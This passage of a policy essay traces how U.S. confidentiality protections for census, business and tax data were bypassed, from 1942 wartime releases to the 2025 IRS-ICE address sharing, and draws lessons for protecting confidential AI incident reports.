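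In 1941 the administration forced Austin to retire. His successor, J.C. Capt, started work on a similar bill within days of taking the job. It passed the Senate but stalled in the House. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt unsuccessfully proposed an executive order to get around the law. He then arranged for an amendment to the Second War Powers bill, which Congress passed in March 1942. The amendment let the Secretary of Commerce give census records to any agency whose head asked for them in writing for use in the war.

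The amendment covered records "now or hereafter" in the department's possession, so it applied to answers people had given in 1940 under a promise of confidentiality. Deleting the answers beforehand would have protected them, but the bureau was still using them to make tables. An agency still studying an AI incident would face the same difficulty.

Some of the bureau's most harmful help to the military did not depend on the suspension, because it consisted of tables that named nobody and so did not break the rule against identifying individuals. The tables showed how many people of Japanese ancestry lived in small areas, down to individual city blocks, and the Army used them in removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The government eventually interned more than 120,000 people. Capt was already discussing releasing small-area tables to military intelligence in January 1942, two months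 before the law changed.

They may have broken another rule in the 1929 law, which forbade using census information to the detriment of the people it related to. Forcing those people from their homes was plainly detrimental, but *The Myth of Census Confidentiality* finds no real basis for applying the ban to tables that harm a group without identifying anyone in it. No court settled the question before Congress suspended the protection.

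The Census Bureau denied for decades that it had also released names. According to Scientific American's *Confirmed*, Anderson and Seltzer published documents in 2007 showing that it had. On 4 August 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area, and the bureau supplied them within seven days.

The Secret Service, then part of the Treasury, wanted the list because a Japanese American man had allegedly talked of killing President Franklin Roosevelt 17 months earlier, on a train to an internment camp. The man had since been in hospital with schizophrenia. The release was legal under the 1942 act. Seltzer thinks the bureau's speed suggests that such requests were routine, but the documents contain no evidence of a similar release about Japanese Americans elsewhere. It is also unclear from them whether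 the Secret Service watched anyone on the list.

The same act also allowed the release of companies' answers. Anderson and Seltzer documented nine episodes between 1942 and 1945 in which the department released, or agreed to release, confidential business information, such as production figures for individual plants. Most of the information went to wartime planning and procurement, and companies seem to have accepted this.

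There were probably many more releases. An executive order required agencies to notify the government's statistical office when they asked for information "of a statistical character." By August 1942, three agencies had failed to do so for at least 31 requests, and the head of the office wrote to remind them. Charles Louis Kincannon, a later census director, objected that the two researchers had treated poor record-keeping as a sign of bad motives (Kincannon (2009), in *Comment on Article by Anderson and Seltzer*). His point about motives is fair, but because the surviving records are incomplete, nobody can say how often officials used the exception.

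The suspension lapsed in March 1947, and the 1929 protections applied again. The expiry date helped because it ended an exception to the protections, whereas in the 2015 cybersecurity law, Congress set the protection itself to expire.

### Companies' own copies

In the 1950s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted companies' census forms as evidence in antitrust cases. Ed Goldfield, a senior census official at the time, recalled telling FTC staff that they could send the same questions to the companies. The staff replied that companies would answer the census more honestly because their answers were guaranteed to be confidential. Goldfield gave this account more than 30 years later, but it is unusually direct evidence for the argument from candor, because the investigators who made the point wanted to break the guarantee.

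The Census Bureau refused to hand over the forms, so the FTC demanded the copies that companies kept in their own files. The St. Regis Paper Company refused. The official form said that the report "cannot be used for purposes of taxation, investigation or regulation." The company lost by six votes to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States* (December 1961). Justice Tom Clark reasoned that section 9 restricted only the officials who received census reports, so it did not protect the company's copies, and that neither the wording on the form nor a presidential proclamation could extend the statute.

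The government was divided. The Commerce Department, the Bureau of the Budget, and the Solicitor General, who represented the government before the Court, all wanted the copies protected. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, wrote that a promise from the government should bind every part of it.

Companies had already begun to react. The census director, Richard Scammon, wrote in June 1961 that some of the largest were missing from a few of the bureau's basic data series. Scammon had an interest in the outcome, but he was describing reports that were already missing. In October 1962 Congress reversed the result with *Public Law 87-813*. The Commerce Department is now the only agency that may demand the copies companies retain, and only for census purposes. Nobody may use those copies as evidence without the company's consent. The FTC can still ask a company for the underlying facts.

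A firewall clause for AI reports could have the same gap. If it bound only the receiving agency, a regulator could subpoena the developer's copy of an incident report. H.R. 9477 avoids this with its evidentiary privilege, but the EU's AI Act has no equivalent.

### A new reading of an old law

Business data outside the Census Bureau had weaker protection. The Bureau of Mines collected voluntary reports from oil companies, which could tick a box to keep their figures confidential. In 1957, the Justice Department requested these reports for an antitrust investigation.

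The Justice Department relied on the Federal Reports Act of 1942, which let an agency pass on confidential information if the recipient could collect the same information itself, backed by criminal penalties for refusing to provide it. Statistical officials had read this as a way to avoid sending companies duplicate surveys. The Justice Department argued that its ability to obtain subpoenas met this condition. The Interior Department, which oversaw the Bureau of Mines, refused at first but gave in that September after the attorney general pressed it. Statistical officials decided not to object in writing, and one of them wrote that the fewer people who knew about the case, the better.

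The Justice Department used a similar argument in 1991, when it decided that the federal energy statistics agency had to give company data to any federal agency that wanted it for official use. In 2002, 45 years after the department first obtained the oil companies' reports, Congress passed a general law on identifiable data collected under a pledge of purely statistical use. The law bars any other use of the data unless the respondent consents.

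### The Arab American tables

In August 2002, the Census Bureau gave a table of cities with at least 1,000 residents of Arab ancestry to an agency that later became part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In December 2003, it supplied a second table of more than a thousand pages, which counted people by ZIP code and divided them into groups such as Egyptian, Iraqi and Lebanese. The public learned of the tables in July 2004, after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) obtained documents through a freedom-of-information request (EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census*).

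A customs official had told the bureau that the data would help decide which languages to use on airport signs about carrying currency. In *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, El-Badry and Swanson (2007) asked why this required data by ZIP code or data on cities without airports. They also noted that, according to the 2000 census, 98 percent of Arab Americans spoke English fluently. Clemetson reported in *Coalition Seeks Action on Shared Data on Arab-Americans* that the customs commissioner said his agency had sought similar data on other ethnic groups. EPIC found no sign of this. None of these accounts shows that officials used the tables to investigate anyone.

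Kincannon, then the census director, said the tables were entirely legal and that the same data were already on the bureau's website, according to American City & County's *Census Bureau Adopts Policy On Sensitive Data Release*. The bureau nevertheless began reviewing all requests for special tables, including those from law enforcement. The customs agency required a senior official to approve its requests for sensitive census data. Officials could still download public tables under both changes.

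Anderson and Seltzer argue that the usual distinction between individual records and totals leaves out "meso data," which are totals for areas small enough that officials can use them to target a vulnerable group. National totals rarely allow this. Published totals about AI incidents would resemble meso data because readers could often identify the developer, as in the California example. An official could then subpoena that developer without opening the confidential report.

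### The closed list in the tax code

Before 1976, a president could open tax returns to other agencies by executive order. Richard Nixon's White House had sought tax information about political opponents, and Congress responded to the Watergate scandal by rewriting section 6103 of the tax code. Congress also wanted to protect voluntary compliance, since taxpayers disclose more when they trust the Internal Revenue Service. Tax returns and related information are now confidential unless a statute permits disclosure, so a president who wants a new exception must ask Congress for it.

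The IRS may disclose tax information to state tax agencies, certain congressional committees and federal criminal investigators, among others. Investigators of crimes unrelated to tax normally need a judge's order to see what a taxpayer told the IRS. Under section 6103(i)(2), they can obtain some other information, such as reports from a bank, with only a written request from the head of their agency. The request must state the taxpayer's name and address, the tax years, the legal authority for the investigation and why the information is relevant.

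An official who willfully makes an unauthorized disclosure commits a felony. Taxpayers can also sue the government for at least $1,000 for each unlawful disclosure, or for their actual losses if those are higher. But the government owes no damages if the disclosure resulted from a good-faith but mistaken reading of section 6103. So an agency that adopts a new legal theory may be able to disclose records under it without owing damages, at least until a court rejects it.

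### Sharing addresses with immigration enforcement

In April 2025, the IRS and DHS agreed to share information about immigrants with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which wanted current addresses. Several IRS officials quit as a result, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026), but the agreement went ahead.

Investigators generally need a judge's order to obtain information that came from the taxpayer. Section 6103(i)(2) excludes a taxpayer's identity, including the address, from this category, even though the address usually comes from the taxpayer. Relying on this provision, the government concluded that ICE could obtain addresses with a written request.

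The request must already contain an address. The government interpreted this to mean that ICE could submit an old address and receive a newer one. Opponents thought Congress meant the provision for investigators who already knew where someone lived and wanted other information. The provision also covers only criminal investigations, while most deportation cases are civil.

In summer 2025, ICE asked the IRS for the addresses of 1.28 million people. Dottie Romo, the IRS's chief risk and control officer, told a court on 11 February 2026 that the agency could match only 47,289 of them, less than 4 percent. Romo also admitted that for fewer than 5 percent of those matched, the IRS had supplied address information when ICE's own was incomplete (Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*). That would be at most about 2,360 people.

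Two groups of plaintiffs brought the main cases in Washington:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Federal district court | Refuses to block the agreement at the request of immigrant groups |
| November 2025 | Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, same court | Blocks the sharing in a separate case led by the Center for Taxpayer Rights |
| 24 February 2026 | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit) | Upholds the May 2025 refusal |
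| 26 February 2026 | Judge Kollar-Kotelly | Finds that the IRS broke the law about 42,000 times |
| 8 September 2026 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the November 2025 injunction |

By late February 2026, another federal judge had also blocked the agreement.

In its February ruling, the D.C. Circuit largely accepted the government's reading. The court said the text makes it "crystal clear" that the IRS may disclose an address after "a complete request from the proper party," as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*.

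Kollar-Kotelly found that the IRS had not checked whether ICE's requests met the legal requirements, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. District Court Finds IRS Violated Confidentiality Laws by Sharing Taxpayer Addresses* (2026). She wrote that under this system, ICE could have entered "Don't Care 12345" as an address and still received the real one (Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*). Her count of 42,000 violations, reported in Farrell's *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says* (2026), is far higher than the number of errors the IRS admitted. The IRS counted cases in which ICE's address was visibly incomplete, while the judge apparently also counted cases the IRS had failed to check.

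In September, the D.C. Circuit found that the plaintiffs had the right to sue and that the arrangement probably broke the law, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The two appeals rulings are compatible if the first concerned what the statute permits after a valid request and the second concerned a policy that didn't require one. The IRS might therefore be able to share addresses lawfully if ICE submitted complete requests for people it was criminally investigating, though submitting them for 1.28 million people would be very hard.

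The court also warned that the IRS was "on notice twice over" about the legal problems with its summer 2025 disclosures, and that officials could face criminal penalties for willful violations (FedScoop). The government would now struggle to claim good faith if it repeated those disclosures. But the injunction is preliminary, and it came months after ICE had received the addresses.

### Which safeguards worked, and when

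| How the limit gave way | Example | What helped | When it helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Census records, 1942 | Austin's opposition and delay in the House; later, the expiry date | Before the harm, for about two years; then not until 1947 |
| Reinterpretation | Oil companies' reports, 1957 | A new statute | 45 years later |
| A gap in the law | Companies' census copies, 1961 | An amendment by Congress | Ten months after the ruling |
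| Lawful release of totals | Arab American tables, 2002 and 2003 | A freedom-of-information request, then internal review | Seven months after the second table |
| Failure to follow the rules | Taxpayers' addresses, 2025 | Lawsuits by outside groups | Months after the disclosures |

Only the resistance to repeal worked before officials had the information. It depended on a director willing to refuse and an administration worried about the census and an election. The administration replaced the director after the election. Resignations at the IRS had even less effect, because those who quit could no longer refuse a request.

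Prison penalties had little effect in these episodes. They did not apply to the wartime releases, which Congress had authorized, or to the Arab American tables, which were legal. In the tax case, prosecutors would have to prove that officials acted willfully, and those prosecutors work for the same administration that made the agreement.

Lawsuits were more effective, but they were slow. Individual taxpayers had no easy way to learn that the IRS had shared their addresses, so organizations had to sue, and they first had to show that they had the right to do so. A developer could more easily sue over its own report if it knew about the transfer. Notifying 1.28 million taxpayers in advance would have been expensive, but an agency that held reports from five developers could, at almost no cost, give each one a week's notice before sharing its report. A judge could then stop an unlawful transfer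 before it happened.
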